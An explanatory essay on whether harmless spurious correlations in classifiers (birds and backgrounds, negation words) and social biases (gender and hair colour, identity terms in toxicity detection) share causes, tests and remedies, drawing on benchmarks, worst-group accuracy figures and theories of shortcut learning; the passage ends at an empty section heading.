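# Whether innocuous spurious correlations and harmful social biases share mechanisms and fixes

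## Shortcuts, social bias and the question of whether they are one problem

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into categories. Training adjusts the program until its answers match the labels, so any property of the input that helps predict the label can become part of the rule it learns, including properties the developers never meant it to use.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained two image classifiers in the same way and measured their failures with the same metric. One classifier sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, and landbirds. Most waterbirds in its training photographs appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so it relies partly on the background and often labels a gull in a forest as a landbird. The other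 sorts photographs of celebrities by whether their hair is blond. Nearly all the blond people in its training photographs are women, so it relies partly on gender and often fails to recognise blond men as blond.

A *spurious correlation* is a link between an input feature and the label that the developer does not want the model to use. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on such a link and works on the training data. The *core feature* is the one the developer does want the model to use, here the bird itself or the hair itself. The link between water and waterbirds is an *innocuous correlation* because it does not concern any group of people. The link between gender and hair colour involves a *protected attribute*, a personal characteristic such as sex, race, age or religion that law or ethics bars from influencing certain decisions. A model that uses this link can show a *social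 bias*, a systematic and unwarranted difference in how it treats or depicts people according to their group. The bird classifier and the hair classifier may not have the same fault, even though they share the same number.

### Training, groups and the worst group

Ordinary training goes by the name *empirical risk minimization*, or ERM. Each training example pairs an input x (a photograph) with a label y (waterbird or landbird). The developer chooses a loss function ℓ, which gives a larger penalty the further the model's answer lies from the label, and an optimizer then looks for the model parameters θ that make the average penalty over all n examples as small as possible:

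θ_ERM = argmin over θ of (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Every example has equal weight in this average, so a type of example that makes up 1% of the data gets 1% of the total weight. The formula also doesn't specify how the model should reach its answers. In their survey of the field, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) point out that the bird classifier receives only images and labels, with no information about what makes a waterbird a waterbird. They build on work by Geirhos and colleagues, who described a shortcut as an unintended solution that still performs well on the training data.

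To see past the average, researchers record one more thing about each example, an *attribute* a that they suspect the model of using. For the birds it is the background. A label and an attribute value together define a *group*, so two labels and two backgrounds give four groups. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, list how many training photographs fall into each:

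| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| **Landbird** | 3,498 | 184 |
| **Waterbird** | 56 | 1,057 |

Consider a rule that ignores the bird altogether and answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water. It gets 4,555 of these 4,795 photographs right, or 95%. It also gets every one of the 184 landbirds on water wrong, and every one of the 56 waterbirds on land. Average accuracy hides this completely, and for that reason the field reports *worst-group accuracy*, the minimum over groups of the accuracy within the group:

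worst-group accuracy of f = min over g of P( f(x) = y | the example belongs to g )

The background rule scores 95% on average and 0% in its worst group. The classifier that Sagawa and colleagues trained with ERM scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group, so it had learned a good deal about both birds and backgrounds. It classified the training photographs correctly in every group, including the exceptions, and the gap between average and worst-group accuracy appeared only on new photographs.

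That 60.0% depends partly on how the model was trained. When the same researchers stopped ERM after a single pass through the data, average accuracy stayed at 93.8% but worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%. Comparisons of worst-group accuracy between datasets therefore need some care, because the figure reflects the training procedure as much as the dataset.

### Four benchmarks

Most of the evidence on this question comes from four datasets. Two contain an innocuous correlation and two contain a social one. Each pair has one image dataset and one text dataset.

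The correlation in **Waterbirds**, the bird dataset, is artificial. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) and land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They put 95% of the birds of each type on the matching background and 5% on the other. In the test set, they split each type evenly between the two backgrounds so that there are enough of the rare combinations to measure. Hill and colleagues note that some of the birds are mislabeled, but they use the same uncorrected version as everyone else.

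**MultiNLI** is a text dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. The attribute is whether the hypothesis contains *nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that these words strongly indicate a contradiction, and traced such cues to the stock strategies crowd workers used to write hypotheses. Using such cues, they could classify more than half of MultiNLI correctly, while guessing among three equally common labels would get a third right. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) suggests, plausibly, that workers used negation because it takes little thought. For example, a worker who needs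 to contradict "A boy in a large pool" can write "Nobody is in a pool". The negation words appear in only about 7% of the training examples, however.

**CelebA**, the collection of celebrity faces, has 162,770 training photographs tagged for many facial attributes. Sagawa and colleagues used the blond hair tag as the label and the "male" tag as the attribute. Only 1,387 of the training photographs show blond men. The correlation differs from the one in Waterbirds. Gender alone would predict hair colour poorly, since about three quarters of the women are not blond either, but a model can learn to answer "not blond" for every man and be wrong about only 2% of them.

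**CivilComments** is a toxicity-detection dataset of comments posted under online news articles. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), which released the data, defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would make someone want to leave the conversation. People often attack certain groups online, so the names of those groups appear disproportionately often in toxic comments. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020) reports that annotators rated about 28% of the comments tagged "black" as toxic, against about 11% of all comments. A classifier can learn this correlation and flag a harmless comment because it mentions Black people. Borkan and colleagues list several possible sources of the skew, including the mix of people who comment, the prejudices of the labellers,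 and how comments were selected for labelling.

*WILDS*, a collection of benchmarks (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), gave CivilComments the form that most later work uses. This version has 450,000 comments, tagged for mentions of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. The tags don't record who wrote a comment, so the benchmark can show whether a classifier treats comments that mention Black people differently, but not whether it treats Black commenters worse.

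Each identity gives two groups, toxic and non-toxic, for sixteen in all, and the groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities. The split by label is there for a reason. Suppose a classifier is 85% accurate on comments about Muslims and 85% accurate on comments about Christians. It might still make nearly all its errors on the first set by flagging harmless comments and nearly all its errors on the second by letting abuse through, and the two accuracies would look equal. (Some later papers, Hill and colleagues' among them, merge the eight identities into a single attribute, "mentions an identity", which leaves four groups. Worst-group figures from the two versions are not comparable.)

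The table below compares the four. The third column, based on Hill and colleagues' counts, shows how much the attribute shifts the label in the training data. The accuracies are for ERM and come from Sagawa and colleagues for the first three rows and Koh and colleagues for the last.

| Benchmark | Attribute | How often the label occurs with and without the attribute | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
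|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Water background | Waterbird: 85% and 2% | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| MultiNLI | Negation word | Contradiction: 76% and 30% | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| CelebA | Woman (without: man) | Blond: 24% and 2% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| CivilComments | Mention of an identity | Toxic: 16% and 8% | 92.2% | 56.0% |

All four benchmarks show high average accuracy and much lower worst-group accuracy. The table cannot support the further claim that the gap is wider for gender than for backgrounds, or wider for identities than for negation words, because the innocuous and social correlations differ in strength and shape as well as content. In the two innocuous benchmarks, the attribute makes one label likely, while in the two social ones it only makes a rare label somewhat less rare. The tasks, models and group sizes also differ.

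A low worst-group score is also imperfect evidence of a shortcut. Toxic comments are a small minority of CivilComments, and a classifier can do badly on them simply because they are rare. When Koh and colleagues trained a model on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, without rebalancing the identities mentioned, worst-group accuracy rose from 56.0% to 69.2%. They add that some groups may be inherently harder to classify, for instance because annotators disagree more about comments that mention them.

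Error rates still differ with the identity mentioned, though. Koh and colleagues found that a model trained to balance its losses on toxic and non-toxic comments wrongly flagged about 7% of non-toxic comments that mention Christians, 24% of those that mention LGBTQ people, 27% for White people and 28% for Black people.

### One test suite for both kinds

Research on spurious correlations has included both innocuous shortcuts and social biases from the start. Sagawa and colleagues introduced Waterbirds in a paper about Group DRO, a training method that minimizes loss on the worst-performing group instead of average loss. They tested it on three datasets, with correlations involving backgrounds, negation words and gender, and described these as applications with a similar structure, in which a correlation between an attribute and a label fails for some groups. Borkan and colleagues built a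 fourth dataset, CivilComments, to measure unfairness, and Koh and colleagues later recast the same comments as a spurious correlation problem. In 2025, Hill and colleagues introduced all four datasets as standard benchmarks without noting that two of them concern people.

Researchers also describe the two problems in the same terms. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines group robustness as the consistency and fairness of a model's performance across groups. Steinmann and colleagues argue that "shortcut", "spurious correlation", "confounder" and "Clever Hans behaviour" (after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioner's face) all describe one underlying issue. Their examples include both hospital identifiers in medical images and language models whose learned biases make them less fair. *Rank-Constrained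 Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists gender and race as spurious features alongside image textures, backgrounds and clinical cues.

Much of this is convention, and a shared list of examples is weak evidence of a shared problem. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that several research communities pursue the same goal under different names and mostly cite their own members. But the communities they name all study robustness or shortcuts in general, and none is fairness research. Even if they are right, the unity they describe may not extend to social bias.

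Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, defines a model's bias as I(Ŷ; A | Y), the conditional mutual information between its prediction Ŷ and an attribute A given the true label Y. This measures how much knowing the attribute helps you predict the model's answer once you know the right answer. The formula is the same whether A is a background or a gender. Mehta makes the strong claim that two problems with similar scores, and enough overlap in their data, will have similar worst-group accuracy, and that fixes for one should carry over to the other.

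That step looks doubtful, because a classifier that is always right and one that flips a coin both score zero on the measure, although their worst-group accuracies are 100% and 50%. The experiments do not settle it either, because none of the three transfers of a fix that Mehta reports goes from an innocuous correlation to a social one. The transfers are from Waterbirds to coloured digits, from coloured digits to a dataset with unequal classes, and from CelebA to a table of incomes with gender as the attribute.

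"They are the same problem" can mean at least three things:

1. **Same cause.** A model comes to use gender as a cue for hair colour through the same process by which it comes to use water as a cue for waterbirds.
2. **Same detection.** A test that reveals reliance on a background, such as measuring accuracy group by group, also reveals a social bias.
3. **Same fix.** A change to the data, the training or the finished model that stops it from using the background also works when the attribute is gender or race.

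One of these claims can be true while another is false. Collecting more photographs of rare groups might help with both kinds of bias even if the groups are rare for different reasons. Two biases with the same cause might still need different tests if the test labels are reliable for one but reflect prejudice for the other. Borkan and colleagues assume reliable labels in their measures and warn that this assumption fails in some uses.

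If all three claims hold, a developer can develop a remedy on pictures of birds, where data are cheap to collect and mistakes hurt nobody, and expect it to work in a system that moderates comments or screens patients. If only some hold, a model can pass every check developed on birds and still treat people unequally. The developer then needs to know whether to doubt the diagnosis, the test or the remedy.

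## What makes a learned correlation innocuous or harmful

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither quantity causes the other but they vary together by chance or because a third drives both. The usual test for causation is to change one quantity and see whether the other changes. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) gives the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Tides and brightness therefore vary together, but a dam that held back the tide would not change the light. The correlation is statistically spurious, but it is dependable, and a model that predicted the tides from the brightness might do reasonably well.

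Machine learning researchers still use the word "spurious" but have mostly dropped its causal definition. A developer can't intervene on a fixed training set to see what happens, and it is very hard to infer causes from photographs or text alone. Sometimes the word's meaning shifts within a page. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) opens with correlations that do not imply causation, then defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. These properties are different because an attribute can predict something without causing it, as the brightness of the night predicts the tides.

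### Four reasons for calling a correlation spurious

To find out what researchers mean by the word, Bell and Wang searched for papers on spurious correlations, spurious features and shortcuts. They worked out a set of categories on 65 papers and applied it to 222 more, for 287 in all. Only 12 of these (4%) used a causal definition. Most appealed to one or more of four other reasons, so the shares below overlap:

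| Reason | What a model should use, on this view | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | Correlations that hold on unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance | Correlations relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| Harmfulness | Correlations that do no social or ethical harm | 80 | 28% |
| Human-likeness | Correlations a person would use for the same task | 53 | 18% |

The 28% figure comes only from work that already discusses spurious correlations, so the search would miss a fairness paper that uses only the word "bias". "Harmful" does not always have a moral meaning in this literature. The image benchmark *Spawrious* (2023) calls a spurious feature harmful when the feature alone makes a classifier report an object that isn't in the picture.

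Each of the four reasons depends on something outside the data. Relevance depends on the task. Bell and Wang show a photograph from the image collection ImageNet in which an angler poses with a fish. The label is "tench", and only the fish counts as relevant, because the permitted labels include "tench" but not "angler". Generalizability depends on where the model will run, since every correlation fails in some imaginable setting. Human-likeness depends on which humans are used for comparison, and it is a poor guide to social bias because people have biases that a developer may want the model to avoid. Harmfulness depends on a decision about which harms count.

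Bell and Wang conclude that what makes a correlation spurious is "rarely a property of the data itself". This seems right, except that once a developer has decided where a model will run, whether a correlation holds there is a matter of fact. Whether using the correlation is acceptable is a different kind of question.

### Whether it holds and whether it harms

The two questions to ask about a learned correlation are whether it will hold where people use the model and whether using it harms or wrongs anyone. Whether a feature seems relevant to the task, or is one a person would use, is mostly a proxy for one of these questions. For example, the background of a photo seems irrelevant to a bird's species largely because birds move around, so the correlation may not hold in other photos.

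The answers can come apart, which gives four combinations:

| | Little harm to anyone | Serious harm or unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| **Holds where the model is used** | Night brightness and tides; gender and blond hair | Identity words and toxic comments; gender and pictures of nurses |
| **Fails where the model is used** | Water and waterbirds | A hospital's metal marker and pneumonia |

In CelebA and similar photographs, blond hair is correlated with gender, a protected attribute. But Bell and Wang judge this correlation unlikely to do much representational harm, meaning harm from the way a system depicts a group. A photo app that fails to tag a blond man as blond has made a small mistake. The mistake would matter more if the police used the same classifier to search for a blond suspect. Higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA therefore shows that a method helps with a correlation involving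 a protected attribute, but not necessarily with one that causes serious harm.

Identity words in toxic comments are a harder case. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, trained a toxicity classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test set were toxic. If the training data had the same share, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a comment containing the word is toxic:

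P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) · P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

The word "gay" is a good clue because it raises the chance that a comment is toxic from about 10% to almost 60%. Bell and Wang regard the general pattern, that people direct abuse at minorities, as true and stable. But about four in ten comments containing the word are innocent, and a classifier that relies on it harms the people who wrote them. The classifier gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. This harm occurs even if every label is correct, and labels can also be biased.

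Who is harmed also depends on how a website uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues describe three uses of the same biased classifier. If the site deletes high-scoring comments, it treats people who write about being gay unfairly. If moderators review every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, innocent comments with the word "gay" appear sooner, and other commenters wait longer. If the site publishes all the reviewed comments at once, the bias may not affect any author.

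The problem persisted as the technology changed. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024 and found that they often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. In one test, Google's service marked 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people as toxic, although 200 of them were harmless. All five services also missed a good deal of hate speech that uses insinuation instead of slurs, so slurs are a crude cue even though they are a stable one.

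Dixon and colleagues worked at Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs the moderation service Perspective API. The service will remain active until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and platforms are turning to large language models instead. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight newer systems, including four built for moderation, on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. No system reliably agreed with annotators from those communities, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black speakers. When they added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, the systems' explanations changed more than their decisions. Several of the models, including GPT-4o, are well behind those of late 2026, so current ones may do better.

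### Harm without a social group

The metal marker has no social content. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% showed signs of pneumonia, against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. They measured performance with AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images scored 0.931 on new images from those two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking patients only by their hospital would have scored 0.861 on the Mount Sinai and NIH test.

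To check whether the difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals was to blame, the researchers built training sets that varied the rate at each of the two hospitals while keeping the overall rate at 5%. With equal rates, the model scored 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. A stronger spurious correlation, with rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, raised the score at the training hospitals to 0.899 and lowered it in Indiana to 0.641. The Indiana figures are rough because there were only 39 cases of pneumonia there.

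The marker is a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray's field of view. Zech and colleagues found that a network they had trained to recognise the hospital had learned to detect it, and they inferred that a pneumonia model could use the same cue. Bell and Wang mistakenly describe the pneumonia model as having learned this. A pneumonia model wouldn't need the marker to identify the hospital, because most regions of an image were each enough to do so. Even an innocuous correlation like this can endanger patients, because a model that relies on such cues could miss pneumonia in someone whose X-ray comes from a hospital where the disease was rare in the training data.

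Testing at more hospitals would expose that fault, but it might not expose another that Zech and colleagues discuss. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show tubes, and a model can learn to rely on the tube. That correlation may hold in every hospital. But the patients who most need a diagnosis haven't been treated yet, so they have no tube.

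### True of the world and still objectionable

Pictures of nurses raise a different difficulty, because a request for "a nurse" has no single right answer. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, cite US government figures for 2023 in which women make up 87% of registered nurses and 31% of chief executives. Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, generated 3,000 portraits of nurses with six image models and sorted them by hand. Every portrait showed a woman, although about 390 would have shown men if they had matched the US workforce. The same models varied more on hospital directors, whom four of the six usually drew as men. For chief executives, *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) found that 77.5% of the images showed men, not far above the 69% in the US figures.

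One complaint about these pictures is that they exaggerate, and scoring models on accuracy alone is a poor way to fix that. Suppose you score a model by how often the gender of the nurse it draws matches that of a nurse picked at random. A model that always draws a woman matches 87% of the time, because 87% of nurses are women. A model that draws women 87% of the time and men 13% of the time reflects the real proportions but matches only 77% of the time (0.87² + 0.13²).

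The other complaint would remain even if the images matched real proportions exactly. Bell and Wang point out that a developer who cares about harm has to choose between depicting the world as it is and depicting one where jobs are less tied to gender. The choice matters more if pictures influence people, and Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, found that the rise of images online makes gender bias significantly worse. Reasonable people will disagree about the right proportions, and may want different ones for a recruitment poster and a chart of the current workforce.

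### Why models need such correlations

If spurious correlations were bad in themselves, you could try to balance every dataset until none remained. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this would fail, and that it would be a mistake even if it worked. They begin with an earlier proposal to treat every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious. A dataset is then balanced when, for every word w and every label y,

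p(y | w) = 1 / |Y|

where |Y| is the number of labels. Their example has four film reviews. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once under each label, so no single word gives anything away. But a model can still memorise pairs of words, and it will then misread "not very good" because it contains "very good". If you balance the pairs as well, "very good" has to be negative as often as it is positive, and the model can't learn anything. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some degree of balancing in between removes the shortcuts and keeps the meaning.

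Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that it would be a mistake because people leave so much unsaid. Someone who asks who the president is rarely adds the country and the year, so a listener needs a default answer. Common sense also consists largely of defaults, such as the assumption that people are happy when they receive a gift. A model that relied only on defaults would make mistakes, since they fail in some contexts, but it would understand very little without them. They would rather teach models to handle more kinds of context, and to abstain or ask when the context is missing.

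In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) distinguish spurious features, such as individual words, that have nothing to do with the label from those the label does depend on. They think the second kind is more common in language tasks. The negation words in MultiNLI seem to be an example of it. A model shouldn't answer "contradiction" whenever "no" appears, but if it ignores the word it will get the meaning wrong.

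Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social biases, such as defaults about which gender does which job. They want to discourage models from having these defaults, which can do harm in uses such as machine translation and automated lending. The exception is sensible, but it doesn't follow from their statistics. "Nurses are women" and "people like gifts" are both usually true and sometimes false, and they differ in how people are affected when a machine assumes them. The exception also doesn't come with a method, and they say balancing is as limited against social biases as against other spurious correlations.

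### Errors that look alike and harm differently

One possible way to tell harmful correlations from innocuous ones is to measure the harm directly, as Angelina Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tried to do in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*. They first asked 80 people which of 80 everyday objects in a standard image dataset Americans associate with men or with women. More than half of respondents saw a stereotype in only 13 of the objects, including handbags for women and trucks for men. Nobody saw a stereotype in 18 others, including the keyboard. Earlier researchers had cited a model's false reports of keyboards in photographs of men as an example of stereotyping.

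They then compared three kinds of mistake in a mock photo search: wrongly finding an oven in pictures of women, which reinforces a stereotype; an oven in pictures of men, which violates one; and a bowl in pictures of women, which is neutral. All three count equally as false positives. Among 600 participants, the kind of mistake made no significant difference to beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards women, though a study with one short exposure can't rule out slow effects. When the researchers asked 100 other people to rate how personally harmful such errors were, from 0 to 9, the stereotype-reinforcing ones scored 0.62 points higher than the neutral ones. The gap was 1.06 points among women and too small among men to distinguish from zero.

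A larger survey complicated this. Women rated errors that reinforce stereotypes as worse than errors that violate them, by 0.25 points, and men did the opposite, by 0.34 points. Much of the men's reaction seems to come from errors about things people wear, such as a model reporting lipstick in a picture of a man. Wang and colleagues suspect anxiety about masculinity or hostility towards transgender people, and argue that developers should give such reactions less weight. They conclude that harm cannot be the only guide. Even with survey data, someone has to decide which complaints deserve a remedy.

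### No statistic of the data can sort them

Training data can't show whether a learned correlation is innocuous or harmful. If we keep the counts in the table of Waterbirds photographs but rename "water" to "man", "land" to "woman" and "waterbird" to "hired", the table describes an employer who hired 85% of the men and 2% of the women. Every statistic computed from the counts stays the same, as does Mehta's measure of bias for a model with the same pattern of answers. A formula that uses only the numbers must therefore put both tables in the same class.

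Training data can't settle whether a correlation will hold elsewhere, either. Zech and colleagues' model did very well on new patients from the hospitals in its training data, and the problem appeared only on the Indiana images. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, reaches a similar conclusion with a small artificial grammar. He shows that the presence or absence of a correlation between a word and a label doesn't establish whether changing the word would change the label. He argues that nearly every feature of a text correlates with the label to some degree, so picking out the correlations that threaten a model's reliability requires knowledge of the subject.

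A developer can get some of that knowledge by collecting more data, such as X-rays from a fourth hospital. But more data on who works as a nurse would not settle how an image model should depict nurses. To decide that, the developer has to know what the pictures are for and who will see them, and then make a judgement that others may dispute.

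## Why training picks up both kinds

If training data contains no information about whether a correlation is harmful, its harmfulness can't affect what a model learns from that data. The model should then learn to use gender the same way it learns to use water. A small example shows how far arithmetic alone supports this.

### A thousand photographs

Suppose you train a classifier on 1,000 photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. The background matches the bird in 950 of them. Some of the birds are distant or half hidden, so what the model can detect of the bird itself points to the right class in only 900. If the two cues fail independently, the photographs divide up like this:

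| | Bird cue right | Bird cue wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Background matches** | 855 | 95 |
| **Background misleads** | 45 | 5 |

The cues agree on 860 photographs, including five where both are wrong, so the model's choice of cue matters only on the other 140. The background gives the right label for 95 of these and the bird for 45, so the model makes the fewest mistakes if it always follows the background. It then scores 95% on average but 0% on the 50 photographs with a mismatched background. A model that followed the bird would score about 90% in every group, but ERM selects the background because its average accuracy is higher.

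Suppose the photographs instead show nurses and mechanics. Most of the nurses are women and most of the mechanics are men, so gender matches occupation in 950 photographs, while the visible uniform or tools indicate the right job in 900. The numbers in the table stay the same, and the trained model calls every male nurse a mechanic and every female mechanic a nurse.

Real datasets can be more lopsided than this. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) reports label counts for SNLI, an older dataset for the same inference task as MultiNLI. Of the training examples containing "nobody", 2,368 are contradictions and 13 are not. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever the word appears is right on 99.5% of these examples, so understanding the sentences could add little to its accuracy on them.

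The example depends on the core feature being the weaker cue. If the bird cue were right in 960 photographs, it would be right in 48 of the conflicts and the background in 38, so minimising the loss would favour the bird. Waterbirds is closer to this case, because nearly all its labels match the birds in the pictures. Models trained with ERM still rely on the background, so the final loss can't be the whole explanation.

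### Easy features can beat better ones

Another part of the explanation is that some features are easier to extract than others. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity* (how reliably it indicates the label) from its *availability* (how easily a model can extract it from the input). They generated artificial datasets in which the core feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and the shortcut did so no more often. They then made the shortcut more available by scaling up its contribution to the input. With enough scaling, neural networks relied mainly on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. Adding layers strengthened this effect, while purely linear models showed little of it.

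The same thing happened with pictures. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours each gave a clue to the class, and trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to classify the drawings. When the circle was larger, the network relied too heavily on its colour, even if the square's colour was the better clue. This may be why networks rely on the background more than the bird, since a background usually fills more of the picture. Gender could also be highly available in a portrait, because the face, hair and clothes all give clues to it, and Hermann and colleagues count repetition as a form of availability.

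Networks also show a *simplicity bias*, a tendency to rely on simple features and neglect complex ones. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues that demonstrated this. Each training image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image perfectly. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the vehicle changed nothing. Neither larger networks nor several standard remedies helped.

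However, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* found that the most important components inside such networks do respond to the vehicle. A network can apparently learn a complex feature without using it in its answers, which matters for any remedy that tries to recover the neglected feature.

It's also unclear whether simplicity is the cause. *Position* (2026), a paper urging researchers to study how models change during training, reviews evidence that networks learn differences between class averages before subtler statistics. It adds that networks may instead favor patterns that are frequent in the data, and that simple patterns may just happen to be frequent. Either explanation would apply to gender as well as to backgrounds.

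More data can sometimes overcome the preference. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. A learner pays once to describe its rule and then pays again for every example to correct the rule's errors. With n examples, a complex rule is worth having when

n · (saving per example) > extra cost of describing the rule

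If the complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.1 bits per example, it gives a shorter total description once there are more than 10,000 examples. Kasetty and colleagues found that neural networks trained on a partly artificial benchmark moved from simple shortcuts to complex features as the data grew, as predicted. But some unreliable cues are complex too, and for those, the theory predicts that less data is safer. A social attribute that shows only in subtle cues, such as a writer's dialect, might be one of these. If so, a larger dataset could stop a model from relying on backgrounds but cause it to rely on ethnicity.

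### The shortcut comes first

Timing matters as well, because what a network learns first affects how much it learns later. Several theoretical papers study this with the *neural tangent kernel*, an approximation in which a very wide network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. The network's task breaks up into separate patterns, and the error that remains on pattern i after training time t shrinks as

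e^(−η · κᵢ · t)

where η is the learning rate and κᵢ is a number (an eigenvalue) that depends on the data and the network. If one pattern's κ is ten times another's, its error has fallen by 65% by the time the other's has fallen by 10%.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) show in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that, for linear networks, κ is larger for patterns from larger clusters of examples. If most of the waterbirds are on water, those photographs form a large cluster and the network learns its features quickly. The large cluster also keeps more influence after training, provided that the examples within clusters vary, as real photographs do. Being common can evidently bias a linear network towards a feature, even though Hermann and colleagues proved that scaling the feature up does not.

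Lim and colleagues then applied one analysis to both kinds of benchmark. In small networks trained on Waterbirds, the fastest-learned features were in the background. In those trained on CelebA, they were around the edges of the face or in the background, not in the hair. This is about the most direct evidence for a shared mechanism. However, an image region is only a rough guide to what a network has learned, and the edges of a face may carry information other than gender.

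*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a simple condition for the shortcut to come first, again using the kernel approximation:

β_s · (2α − 1) > β_c

β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. The spurious feature needs to be only about 11% stronger than the core feature at 95% agreement, but five times as strong at 60%.

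A limitation of these results is that real networks change their features as they learn. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, avoid the approximation. They study a two-layer network trained by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), the standard method of adjusting a model in small steps on random batches of examples. Every input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on the first two:

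y = −x₁ · x₂

The label is +1 when the first two numbers, x₁ and x₂, differ and −1 when they match, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label on its own. The third number, x₃, is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a small share λ of examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

The proof follows the network's weights through training, starting when they are all tiny. The weights on x₃ and the weights that encode XOR both grow geometrically, but the x₃ weights get a large head start because x₃ correlates directly with the label. The initial push on the XOR weights is smaller by a factor of roughly √d, or about 100 when the input has 10,000 numbers. Soon the network's answers depend entirely on x₃.

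In the second phase, the network becomes confident about the examples that fit the shortcut. Those examples then barely change the weights, so little training signal remains for learning XOR. As d grows, accuracy tends to 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and to 0% on the exceptions. This happens with about as much training data as the network would need to learn XOR if the shortcut weren't there.

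The theorem needs strong assumptions, namely that no label is wrong, that the shortcut is a single number while the core feature is a combination of two, and that λ shrinks towards zero as the input gets longer. When λ stays fixed at a large enough value, simulations suggest that the network eventually learns XOR. It still keeps the shortcut, and it stores the two in separate sets of neurons.

LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse an idealised single neuron, and that analysis shows why rare exceptions exert so little pressure. Once the neuron has learned the shortcut, the core feature grows at the rate

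R = 2λ(1 − λ) · log((1 − λ)/λ)

This is about 0.28 when 5% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so with a fifth as many exceptions, the core feature grows about a third as fast. A large network can also memorise its few exceptions, as Sagawa and colleagues' bird classifier seems to have done.

The proof is the same whether x₃ stands for water or for a person's recorded sex. It is harder to say whether real attributes resemble x₃, since a photograph doesn't represent either water or gender as a single number.

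### Changing how a classifier learns

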